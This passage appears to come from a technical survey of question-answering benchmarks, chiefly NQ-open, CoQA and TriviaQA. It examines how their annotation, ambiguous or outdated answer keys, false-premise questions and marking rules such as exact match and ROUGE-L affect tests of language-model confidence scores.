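False or unverifiable premises are common among the discarded questions. For *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), two researchers read 100 unanswerable development questions that began with words such as "who" or "when". They agreed that 30 rested on an assumption that could not be verified from the page. Allowing for other types of question, the paper estimates that about 21% of all unanswerable questions rest on such an assumption.

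A reliable model should object to a question with a false premise instead of guessing, but NQ-open contains few such questions by design. It doesn't penalize a model for inventing a 2008 Harry Potter film or reward it for correcting the premise. A high AUROC on NQ-open shows that a confidence score separates right from wrong answers when the answer key contains an answer, but not that the score would be low for a question with a false premise.

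#### The record of agreement

NQ-open does not record how many annotators gave each answer, so an answer that all five chose looks the same as one that a single annotator chose while the other four found nothing. Researchers therefore lack the best available evidence of which answer keys are doubtful. They also cannot check whether a model is most uncertain on the questions that divided annotators. This matters because uncertainty about a vague query is reasonable and should not count against a confidence score.

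The list also doesn't show whether its entries are alternatives or parts of one answer. In the example on Hugging Face's dataset card, the question is about the names of South Africa's metropolitan municipalities, and the key has seven entries. Exact match treats each entry as a complete answer, so it marks a model correct for naming one municipality but wrong for listing them all.

South Africa has eight metropolitan municipalities, and the list omits Cape Town. The five-token limit probably removed it, since "City of Cape Town Metropolitan Municipality" has six words and the seven listed names all have five or fewer.

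The original development file is public and still has all five annotators' decisions for each question. Researchers could match the 3,610 questions to that file and report results separately for those on which at least two annotators gave a short answer. This would take almost no work compared with running the models, and would show how much of a confidence score's apparent failure comes from questions that the model should have left unanswered under the official rule.

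## CoQA: conversations about a passage

CoQA is poorly suited to closed-book tests, because a question such as "How many?" cannot be answered without the passage and the preceding conversation. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) designed CoQA to test whether programs could follow such a conversation.

### How two workers made a conversation

Pairs of workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the conversations in CoQA. Both workers saw the same passage, and one asked questions while the other answered them. When the questioner typed a word that appeared in the passage, the software suggested rephrasing, so that programs could not rely on matching words. The answerer first highlighted the part of the passage that supported the answer. The software copied that text into the answer box, and the answerer edited it into a natural reply. This kept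 the answers close to the passage's wording, which limits the ways to phrase the same answer and makes marking easier.

One passage is about Jessica, who is turning 80 and expects a visit from her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The questioner first asks who had a birthday, and the answer is "Jessica". In the next question, "How old would she be?", "she" refers to that answer, and the reply "80" comes straight from the passage. The questioner then asks whether she planned to have any visitors. The answerer highlights the words about Annie coming over and replies "Yes". The fourth question is "How many?" The passage gives no number, so the answerer counts the names and writes "Three". The last question is "Who?", which could refer to anyone in the story without the earlier questions about visitors. The answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh".

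The full dataset has about 127,000 questions on 8,399 passages, or about 15 per passage. The passages average 271 words and come from seven domains: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science. Reddit and science passages appear only in the hidden test set, according to Stanford NLP's download page, *CoQA*. Reliability studies therefore tend to use the development set, which has 100 passages from each of the other five domains. *CSS* (2024), for example, tests an uncertainty score on the same 7,983 development questions as Lin's group.

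Those 7,983 questions come from only 500 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Margins of error that treat the questions as independent are therefore too narrow. If the correlation between results on the same passage were 0.1, the standard correction for clustered samples would make the 7,983 questions equivalent to about 3,200 independent ones.

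Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the first question about each story. This also stops near-duplicate questions from appearing in both the training and test data of a hallucination detector. But a first question never depends on an earlier turn, so their version of CoQA is an ordinary reading test.

### Short answers, many of them "yes" or "no"

CoQA's answers average 2.7 words. About two-thirds of them appear in the passage word for word, ignoring case and punctuation. Most of the others are "yes" (11.1% of all answers) or "no" (8.7%). In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) independently checked 50 development passages and found a similar combined share of yes/no answers, 21.4%.

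Yatskar also calculated that a program limited to copying a stretch of the passage or replying "yes", "no" or "unknown" could score as high as 97.8 out of 100. CoQA therefore mostly tests whether a model can find the right part of a text, and hardly tests whether it can compose an answer.

Finding the right part of the passage can still take some thought. Reddy and colleagues examined 150 questions and found that 27.2% neither shared wording with the supporting text nor paraphrased it. One asks whether a character was loud and boisterous. The only evidence in the supporting text is that he put his feet down as softly as a cat, so the reader has to infer that he was not.

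The yes-or-no questions make reliability harder to test because a model can guess the right answer. A model that answered "yes" to all of them without understanding anything would be right 56% of the time, and its correctness labels would not show that it was guessing.

Yes-or-no questions can also distort uncertainty scores that depend on how many different answers a model gives. With only two possible answers, semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.69, the value for an even split between "yes" and "no". If a model answering an open question gives one answer 60% of the time and each of four others 10% of the time, its entropy is 1.23, which indicates much more uncertainty than the even split. Yet if the model's probabilities are accurate, its most likely answer is right 60% of the time on the open question and only 50% of the time on the yes-or-no question. Reporting results for yes-or-no questions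 separately would avoid this problem.

Only 1.3% of CoQA's questions have no answer in the passage, and their stored answer is "unknown". Yatskar found just five such questions in the 50 passages and judged that two of them did have answers. Like NQ-open, CoQA therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model declines to answer when it should.

### Three more answers, collected as a guessing game

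A question can have several good answers. One passage describes the 2013 election for governor of Virginia, and a questioner asks who is running against the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe. The stored answer is "Ken Cuccinelli", but "a Republican candidate" would also be acceptable. To allow for this variation, Reddy and colleagues collected three additional answers to every development and test question.

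Each question in CoQA followed from the original answer to the one before, so new workers could not simply answer the questions independently. If the original worker had replied "a Republican candidate", nobody would have asked which party the candidate belonged to. The builders therefore made the task a game. A new worker answered a question, saw the original answer and checked whether the two matched. For each later question, the worker tried to guess the original answer, with the whole conversation so far on the screen.

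In a pilot, this setup raised the measured agreement between people by 5.4%. Part of the gain presumably came from keeping the new workers on the same topic as the original pair. Another part probably came from imitation, since after a few turns a worker can see whether the original answerer prefers "yes" or a full sentence and copy the habit. The agreement figures are therefore likely to be higher than if people had answered independently. The game may also have made the answer key less varied, and so less likely to include the wording of a model with a different style.

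### How CoQA's own score works

CoQA's official score is F1 computed over words rather than whole answers. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" don't count. If the reference is "three" and the model correctly answers "three visitors", precision is one half, recall is 1 and F1 (their harmonic mean) is 67 out of 100.

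Reddy and colleagues scored the model against four reference answers by leaving out each answer in turn, taking the model's best match among the remaining three, and averaging the four results. Taking the best match among all four would be unfair to people, because a person's answer is itself one of the four and can be compared with only three others.

The CoQA paper mentions a question about whether Jenny liked her new room, which people answered with both "yes" and "she loved it". Suppose the four references were "yes", "she loved it", "she loved it" and "she loved her room". CoQA scores an answer against four sets of references, each leaving out one of the four, and averages the results. A model that answers "yes" scores 100 on the three sets that contain "yes" and 0 on the other, where no reference shares a word with its answer. Its average is 75, even though the answer is entirely correct.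 "Yes, she did" would average only 46, because the extra words lower its precision.

The four people in this example would average 64 when scored against one another, while a model that answered "she loved it" would score 100. A model can therefore beat the human score by choosing the most common wording, without understanding the passage any better. By September 2019, the best systems on Stanford NLP's public ranking had reached 90.7, compared with 88.8 for people.

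Much of the 11% shortfall in the human score comes from wording, so it doesn't mean that people get 11% of the questions wrong. On the development set, where the overall human score is 89.8, agreement varies with the type of answer.

| Type of answer | Share of questions | Agreement between people (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or other entity | 28.7% | 92.2 |
| Other noun phrase | 19.6% | 88.6 |
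| "Yes" | 11.1% | 95.6 |
| "No" | 8.7% | 95.7 |
| Number | 9.8% | 91.2 |
| Date or time | 3.9% | 91.5 |
| Anything else | 18.1% | 80.8 |
| No answer in the passage (a separate count) | 1.3% | 72.3 |

People agree least on questions with no answer in the passage, where they differ over whether the text implies one. Annotators had the same difficulty with Natural Questions.

A reliability test needs each answer marked right or wrong, and an F1 score of 75 doesn't show which it is. Kuhn's and Lin's groups therefore used CoQA's answers but not its F1 rule.

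### How much the questions depend on the conversation

Roughly 70% of the 150 questions in the sample depended on earlier turns of the conversation. In 49.7% of the sample, the question contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred back to an earlier turn. Another 19.8% had no such word but still depended on the conversation, for example "Where?" The remaining 30.5% made sense on their own.

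Reddy and colleagues gave people 300 questions of only one or two words and varied how much of the preceding conversation they showed. People scored 86.4 with the full history and 19.9 with none. They scored 79.8 with only the previous turn and 85.3 with the last two, so they rarely needed to look further back.

These very short questions are an extreme case. Ohsugi, Saito and colleagues tested a program built on Google's BERT language model on the whole development set in *A Simple but Effective Method to Incorporate Multi-turn Context with BERT* (2019). It scored 79.6 when given the two previous turns and 72.8 when given none. Evidently, many questions can be answered without the earlier turns, either because they contain enough clues or because a guess of "yes" happens to be right.

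### The model sees the correct earlier answers

In the official CoQA test, the conversation history contains the dataset's answers to earlier questions, even if the model answered differently. Kuhn's group used the same setup, as did *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), which studies when a model should withhold its answer.

This arrangement corrects the model's mistakes in the conversation history. If a model answers "Two" to "How many?" when Jessica expects three visitors, it loses the point for that question, but the history for the next question still contains "Three", which shows how many names to look for. A chatbot in a real conversation would have its own "Two" in the history and might well name two people.

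Several groups have measured the difference by putting the model's own answers into the history. Some of the best-known work used only QuAC, a similar dataset in which the questioner could not see the passage. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used QuAC because people who seek information usually haven't read the text. *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering* (Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci, 2021) also left out CoQA. Three other groups reported results for CoQA: Ohsugi and colleagues; Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (*Do not let the history haunt you*, 2020); and Bai, Wang and colleagues (*Auto-ACE*, 2024).

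| Source | Program | Dataset | F1 with correct earlier answers | F1 with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandya and colleagues | SDNet | CoQA | 76.0 | 71.6 |
| Ohsugi and colleagues | BERT | CoQA | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Bai and colleagues | BERT | CoQA | 72.8 | 71.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | RoBERTa | CoQA | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| Ohsugi and colleagues | BERT | QuAC | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Siblini and colleagues | BERT-HAE | QuAC | 63.4 | 53.5 |
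| Li and colleagues | ExCorD | QuAC | 67.7 | 61.2 |

The loss is 1.5 to 4.4 points on CoQA and 6.5 to 9.9 on QuAC. The smallest losses, in the two rows from Bai and colleagues, may understate the problem, because those programs had also trained on their own earlier answers and could adapt to the errors.

Ohsugi and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to what the questioner could see. CoQA's questioners had read the passage, so their questions contain more clues to where the answer is, and the earlier questions can partly substitute for the earlier answers. When the group removed the earlier answers but kept the earlier questions, the score on CoQA fell only to 77.7, slightly above the 77.2 the program scored when the history included its own answers, some of which were misleading.

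An example from Mandya and colleagues shows how one wrong answer can lead to another. In a children's story, a girl and her dog walk into the woods. The girl is scared and thinks of turning back, while the dog is very interested in something in the bushes. Asked about the dog's feelings, SDNet wrongly answered "little". The next question was "How did he feel?" SDNet answered "was acting very interested" when the conversation history contained the correct earlier answer, but when the history contained its own answer, "little", it answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl.

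All these programs are small by current standards. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes that can carry over into later answers, so its average loss is probably smaller. The effect on confidence scores could still matter, but F1 does not measure it. A model that has chosen the wrong character may answer the next question about that character consistently, and so show little uncertainty. Tests that supply the correct conversation history remove most such cases.

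Replacing the original answers with the model's own creates another problem, because the questions are fixed. Li and colleagues read 100 QuAC conversations with ExCorD's answers substituted and found that 23% of the questions no longer worked. Some referred to a person or event that the new conversation had never mentioned. About a sixth of the faulty questions now had a different correct answer, so grading against the stored answer would give the wrong correctness label. The share of faulty questions is probably lower for CoQA, since its scores fall less, but Li and colleagues did not measure it.

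To get around this, they had people hold new conversations with four programs and judge the answers, and the ranking changed. GraphFlow had beaten BERT by 64.9 to 63.2 in the automatic test with the correct conversation history, but in live conversations people accepted 82.6% of BERT's answers and 81.0% of GraphFlow's. A thorough test of confidence in conversation would need the same kind of human effort, which researchers chose these datasets to avoid.

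Confidence scores may also help limit the effect of wrong earlier answers. Bai and colleagues trained a second program to estimate how likely each earlier answer was to be right, and gave doubtful answers less weight in the conversation history. On CoQA, this raised RoBERTa's score from 75.4 to 77.3, close to the 77.6 it reached when given the correct earlier answers.

### Errors of reading and errors of memory

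Closed-book errors come from gaps in memory, so a suitable document would probably fix many of them. On CoQA the model already has the document, so more text would not help. Unless the answer was marked incorrectly, an error usually means that the model chose the wrong sentence, misunderstood who "he" referred to or failed to draw an inference.

The two kinds of error may also affect confidence scores differently. A model that doesn't know a name can produce many different ones when sampled repeatedly, which raises its semantic entropy. A short passage contains only a few plausible candidates, and a model that misreads it may choose the same wrong one every time. This could be one reason semantic entropy had a lower AUROC on CoQA than on TriviaQA in Kuhn and colleagues' test, although faulty correctness labels could have the same effect.

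A right answer on CoQA is weaker evidence of good reading when the passage describes the real world, because the model may already know the answer. One conversation asks what borders New Jersey to the south, and most language models could answer "the Atlantic Ocean" without the passage. A model that remembers the result of the 2013 Virginia election could name McAuliffe when asked which candidate is winning. Models are most likely to know the answers already for passages from Wikipedia and news articles, which each make up a fifth of the development set. Questions about a story, such as the one about Jessica's visitors, are a better test, unless the model saw the story in training. Researchers could check by running the questions again without the passages and setting aside those the model still answers correctly.

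## Questions and answer keys that are ambiguous, outdated or wrong

One query in Natural Questions asks who the richest club in the championship is. The answer key lists Manchester City, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) note in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* that the query doesn't specify which championship it means, what counts as "richest" or what date applies. If it means the Championship, the second division of English football, the key is wrong, because Manchester City has not played in that division since the division took that name in 2004. No marking rule can fix this, because even a careful person comparing the answer with the key has to reject "Leicester City".

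### Ambiguous questions

*AmbigQA*, by Min, Michael and colleagues, measured how common ambiguity is in NQ-open. Crowd workers were given 14,042 of its questions without the original Wikipedia pages, and they searched English Wikipedia and listed every plausible answer they could find. If they found several, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer, so that only that answer fitted. Two workers did this separately for each development and test question, and a third checked and merged their lists if the lists differed. Each training question had only one worker.

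The workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The table shows the causes of ambiguity in a sample of 100 questions. A question could be ambiguous for more than one reason.

| What is unclear | Share | Question | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | Season 5 (informally) or 7 (legally) |
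| The property | 27% | How many episodes does season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* have? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| The person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does the American football player Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| The type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | The group Hillsong Live or its lead singer on the song, Brooke Ligertwood |
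| The date | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | A different date for each season |
| Two questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

Many questions look clear until someone researches them. For example, someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates this kind of ambiguity, which takes knowledge to notice, from ambiguity that is visible in the wording. It also separates both from questions that have only one reading but many right answers, such as "Name a country that borders Germany", which has nine.

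The figure of over half depends on a strict standard, which counts valid readings that few people intend. For example, most people who ask when a film came out want the date it opened in cinemas, not the date of its premiere. The workers also often listed different answers. When Min and colleagues scored the two workers' lists against each other, the average F1 was only 60.8 out of 100. Huang and colleagues decided against using these annotations as general labels of unclear questions, partly because the workers applied different thresholds.

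Estimates for TriviaQA are much less certain. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, classify 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and it flagged 15.9% as underspecified, meaning that their wording doesn't make clear what is being asked. On 150 questions whose labels an expert had checked, it was right 77% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, it would flag 23% of a dataset that had no underspecified questions, which is more than it flagged in TriviaQA. The true share could therefore be far lower than 15.9%.

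To see how much the flagged questions affected accuracy, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite them. GPT-4o's F1 on the flagged Natural Questions items rose from 37.0 to 57.3. On the flagged TriviaQA questions, F1 rose from 75.8 to 83.6 for GPT-4o but fell from 76.0 to 74.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewriting model had seen the stored answers, so these gains are upper limits on what clearer questions would achieve. The mixed result on TriviaQA suggests that many of its flagged questions were already clear enough.

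Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite the 16% figure and apply the same labelling method to TriviaQA's validation questions, but their results imply that about 48% were flagged as ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82.9% of all the questions, 85.7% of the clear ones and 79.9% of the flagged ones. The overall figure equals the weighted average of the other two only if about 48% of the questions were flagged. Neither 16% nor 48% is a dependable estimate, because the same method produced both.

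In CoQA, ambiguity depends on how much of the conversation the model sees. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses Abg-CoQA, a dataset of CoQA-style questions shown with the passage and only one or two earlier turns. Of the 7,523 questions in Abg-CoQA, 864 (11%) are ambiguous, mostly because a word such as "he" could refer to several people. The official CoQA test shows the whole conversation, which would make some of these questions clear, so the 11% rate does not apply to CoQA.

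### Uncertainty from the question and uncertainty from missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or the data "aleatoric", and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge "epistemic". More training could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A score computed from the spread of a model's answers mixes the two.

Suppose a model has learned the career totals of both Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. Asked about "Clay Matthews", it answers 69.5 half the time and 91.5 the other half, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.69. A model that has learned neither total and picks at random between the same two numbers gets the same score. A question that names Clay Matthews III would distinguish the two models, because the first would always answer 91.5 and its entropy would fall to zero, while the second would still pick at random.

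An ambiguous question can make a knowledgeable model look uncertain, and a valid answer may be marked wrong if it is missing from the key. The combined effect depends on the model and the key.

| The model's repeated answers | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 69.5 and 91.5, equally often | 69.5 only | Uncertainty is high and half of the answers count as wrong, so the score gets credit for detecting errors that the model did not make |
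| 69.5 and 91.5, equally often | Both | Uncertainty is high but every answer counts as right, so the score looks too cautious |
| Always 91.5 | 69.5 only | Uncertainty is low but every answer counts as wrong, so the score looks overconfident |

Answer keys can omit valid answers. One Natural Questions query asks where the greasers, a teenage gang, live in *The Outsiders*. The key is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, which is also true. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) marked this answer wrong when they checked answers against the key by hand for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*.

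Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether ambiguity makes errors harder to predict. They ran five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on closed-book questions and computed six uncertainty scores. They then trained a small network to predict errors from the scores and measured its success with the prediction rejection ratio. The ratio is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the uncertainty ranking is perfect.

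With all six uncertainty scores combined, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA was 0.72 for unambiguous questions and 0.50 for ambiguous ones. Because people labelled the ambiguity, this is good evidence that uncertainty scores work less well on ambiguous questions. On TriviaQA, where a language model labelled the questions, the ratios were 0.86 and 0.83. This small gap is another sign that many of the TriviaQA questions flagged as ambiguous were not ambiguous in a way that mattered.

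They also tested whether knowing if a question is ambiguous improves error prediction. In one version, they trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. In another, they adjusted a question's estimated risk according to its ambiguity. Each version could use either the ambiguity labels or a probability from a second network trained on those labels. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B, using the better version in each case.

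| Dataset and uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped to predict errors more than the labels it was meant to predict, even though the predictions for TriviaQA were poor (an AUROC of 0.62). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. It seems likelier that the second network, which uses features of the model's own answers, also detects direct signs of error. On TriviaQA, one of the six scores was almost useless by itself, with a ratio of 0.20. Adding the labels left the ratio unchanged, while adding predicted ambiguity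 raised it to 0.57. The TriviaQA results are therefore weak evidence that knowing about ambiguity helps to predict errors.

### Answers that have expired

TriviaQA's stored answer to "Who is fifth in line to the throne?" is Princess Beatrice, but *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) gives Prince Harry as the answer for 2025. The right answer has changed repeatedly with the British line of succession.

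| Period | Fifth in line |
|---|---|
| Until July 2013 | Princess Beatrice |
| July 2013 to May 2015 | Prince Andrew |
| May 2015 to April 2018 | Prince Harry |
| April 2018 to September 2022 | Prince Louis |
| From September 2022 | Prince Harry |

TriviaQA's stored answer to the question of who is fifth in line to the British throne is Princess Beatrice. That answer was already four years out of date when TriviaQA came out in 2017, because the quiz question was older than the dataset. A model that confidently answered "Prince Harry" would have been right in 2017 and again in 2025, but it would be marked wrong both times. A model that answered "Princess Beatrice" would get credit for outdated information. A third model might contain information about the whole history of the succession but not today's date, and so spread its answers over several names.

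A corrected answer key can become outdated again. One question in Natural Questions asks which city the next Winter Olympics are in, and the stored answer is Beijing. Pletenev and colleagues give Milan as the answer for 2025. The Milan games ended in February 2026, so the next games are those of 2030 in the French Alps. The question asks for a city, but the French Alps are a region.

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, studied questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked. For example, the player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014, and the newest states were created in 1959 in the United States and in 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi counted a question as dependent on time or place if at least two of three annotators judged that it was. Other workers then wrote down the current and previous answers with their dates.

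Researchers have since used software to make similar estimates of how many questions have answers that can change. Their estimates differ, but all are higher for Natural Questions than for TriviaQA.

| Source | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Choi | Human annotators | About 16.5% (time or place) | Not measured |
| Pletenev and colleagues | A trained classifier | 18% | 6% |
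| Jiang and colleagues | A language model, majority of three votes | 10.2% | 2.2% |

The last row comes from *When Benchmarks Age* by Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025). They also searched the web in July 2025 for the current answer to each time-sensitive question, and found that the answer key was out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. These outdated answers affect about 2.5% of all the questions they examined in Natural Questions and about 0.8% in TriviaQA.

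These estimates are rough. Jiang and colleagues found that about 10% of a sample of their search results were inaccurate, and a wrong search result can make a valid key look expired. But the share of expired keys could be higher in NQ-open, which includes only 3,610 of the 7,830 Natural Questions development questions they counted. It would be about 5% if all the expired keys were in NQ-open.

An older measurement is higher. Zhang and Choi found that the answers to 209 (44%) of 476 time-dependent questions from NQ-open had changed between 2018 and February 2021. That share should have grown by 2025, since few answers change back. However, the two samples differ, and Zhang and Choi deliberately included more questions with answers in tables. Such questions are more likely to depend on time.

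Expired keys are a particular problem for newer models, which are trained on information about more recent events. Jiang and colleagues tried to measure how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the key was outdated. They report that this happened to GPT-4o-mini on 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions. That figure is probably too high. Only 24.19% of those questions had expired keys, so the model would have had to answer almost all of them correctly. It gave the current answer to only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall. A likelier explanation is that the language model used to compare the answers was inconsistent.

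Pletenev and colleagues found that 11 models had only a mild tendency to be less certain about facts that change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. They also gave an error predictor the estimated probability that a question's answer was permanent. On samples of 500 questions, the best AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.59 on Natural Questions and stayed at 0.72 on TriviaQA. Knowing that an answer can change doesn't show whether the model's answer or the answer key is current.

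### Questions with false premises

A question can also rest on a false assumption. One query in Natural Questions is for the stock symbol for Mars candy, but Mars is a private company and has none. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues traced such assumptions to features of the wording. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" implies that some linguist did, and "the stock symbol" implies that one exists. When they asked Google the lightbulb question in January 2021, it returned "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist.

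The 21% estimate for unanswerable questions counts those with an assumption that can't be verified from the supplied Wikipedia page. Such an assumption can still be true, so the estimate is not a rate of false premises. For example, one person asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. The page did not show that anyone sells them, but someone might.

Kim and colleagues also asked five people to compare replies to 100 of these questions. The five preferred replies that explained which assumption had failed over replies that said only that the question was unanswerable. If a question with a false premise does get into NQ-open, the answer in its key is based on that premise, so a model that explains the problem is marked wrong.

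A false premise can also produce two defensible answers. A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", but these are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for answering Wagner. Huang and colleagues' classifier correctly flagged the question, but one of its reasons was a supposed version of "Here Comes the Bride" from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*. The well-known film dates from 1939, so a correct flag does not show that the classifier understood the problem.

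### Plainly wrong keys

The dataset builders' own checks, described in the sections on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, are still important evidence about wrong answer keys, because later audits are small or count several kinds of fault together. Before marking answers by hand, Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed questions whose answers could change or whose keys were evidently wrong. These made up 590 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-open (16%) and 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA (3%). Some of the removed questions may have had correct keys, since an answer that can change may still be current, so these percentages are not error rates. The 16% is close to the estimated share of Natural Questions whose answers can change, so wrong keys may account for only a small part of it.

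Wang, Cheng and colleagues excluded answer keys with severe errors or faulty formatting, but kept some that were factually wrong and judged answers against them. Their manual labels therefore show whether an answer agrees with the key, which does not always mean it is true.

More recently, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) checked 100 TriviaQA keys by hand for *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* and judged 97 right and 5 incomplete (a key can be both). They drew the questions from several groups instead of sampling the whole dataset at random, so the result doesn't give an overall error rate. It does suggest that wrong keys are much less common in TriviaQA than in Natural Questions, where experts found that 16% of short answers were wrong.

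*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a revision of fifteen other benchmarks and gives examples of errors in the reading tests SQuAD2.0, DROP and HotPotQA. The full TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA datasets do not seem to have comparable corrections.

CoQA's answer key has had the least scrutiny of the three. Reddy and colleagues collected extra answers and measured how well people agreed, Yatskar checked 50 passages for particular types of question, and Abg-CoQA covers ambiguity in shortened conversations. But no one appears to have published an audit of how many stored answers are wrong. CoQA has the advantage that its answers do not go out of date, because the right answer is the one the passage supports, even if the world has since changed.

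### Whether to remove these questions

One response is to discard faulty questions before testing a model. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* recommends removing ambiguity from the questions used in future rankings. This makes correctness labels more trustworthy but the test less like real use, because people often type ambiguous queries. A confidence score tested only on clear questions may look better than it would in a search engine or chatbot.

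Min and colleagues instead "embrace this ambiguity as inherent to information seeking", and ask models to return every valid answer with a clarified question for each. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) has the model ask the user what they meant, and supplies clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous queries. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) uses AmbigQA to test how models choose among those three responses, partly because its real search queries can be ambiguous and can also require knowledge the model lacks.

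*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise ambiguous questions in AmbigQA but rarely ask for clarification. A test containing only clear questions would miss this failure, and so would NQ-open's usual marking, which gives no credit for asking.

Ambiguous questions are most worth keeping in Natural Questions, because its questions came from real searches. Researchers could use the AmbigQA development set, which lists the valid answers, and report results separately for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. In TriviaQA, an ambiguous question is a mistake, because a quiz writer usually has one answer in mind, and removing it loses little.

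Adding a date to a question could make an outdated answer key usable again. Zhang and Choi tried adding phrases such as "as of 2017", but this lowered the accuracy of the closed-book model they tested from 27.2% to 19.5% on questions that did not depend on time. Training on dated questions raised it to 26.0%. Current models probably handle dates better, but anyone who repairs the keys this way would still need to check that the added date does not itself cause errors.

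## How a model's answer is marked right or wrong

Even when a question is clear and its answer key is sound, whether an answer is marked correct depends on the marking rule. Kuhn and colleagues applied several rules to the same answers from OPT. On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy was 39.4% under exact match and 50.6% under their preferred rule, a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. On CoQA, where a good answer can be worded in more ways, accuracy was 64.6% and 82.4%, respectively.

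### Exact match and word-overlap F1

Exact match compares the model's answer with each reference in the answer key, after software puts both in lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The answer scores 1 if it is identical to at least one reference, and 0 otherwise. If the only reference is "Nile", "The Nile." scores 1, but "the River Nile" scores 0, as a wrong answer would, because of the extra word "River".

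Word-overlap F1, which CoQA uses for its official score, gives partial credit. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words, and they have *s* words in common, the harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to

F1 = 2*s* / (*a* + *r*).

If the answer key has several reference answers, the software normally keeps the highest score. Researchers then have to choose a cut-off for marking the answer right or wrong, and some accept any score of at least 50 out of 100.

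F1 ignores word order. This is useful when a model writes "Lewis, Sinclair" for "Sinclair Lewis", but "Poland invaded Germany" also gets full marks when the correct answer is "Germany invaded Poland".

### ROUGE-L and the 0.3 cut-off

ROUGE-L takes order into account. It replaces *s* with *L*, the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

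ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*a* + *r*).

"Poland invaded Germany" now scores only 0.33, because no two of its words appear in the same order in the reference, but it still passes at a cut-off of 0.3. A related score, ROUGE-1, ignores word order and is almost the same as word-overlap F1.

The table applies the 0.3 cut-off to five answers. The second and third are examples from Lin and colleagues.

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Verdict of the rule | Sensible verdict |
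|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | She was turning 80 that day | 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29 | Wrong | Right |
| no | They were mean to the other animals | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| the Gulf Cooperation Council | GCC | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| Queen Elizabeth II | Queen Elizabeth I | 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67 | Right | Wrong |
| November 9, 2018 | September 8, 2018 | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 | Right | Wrong |

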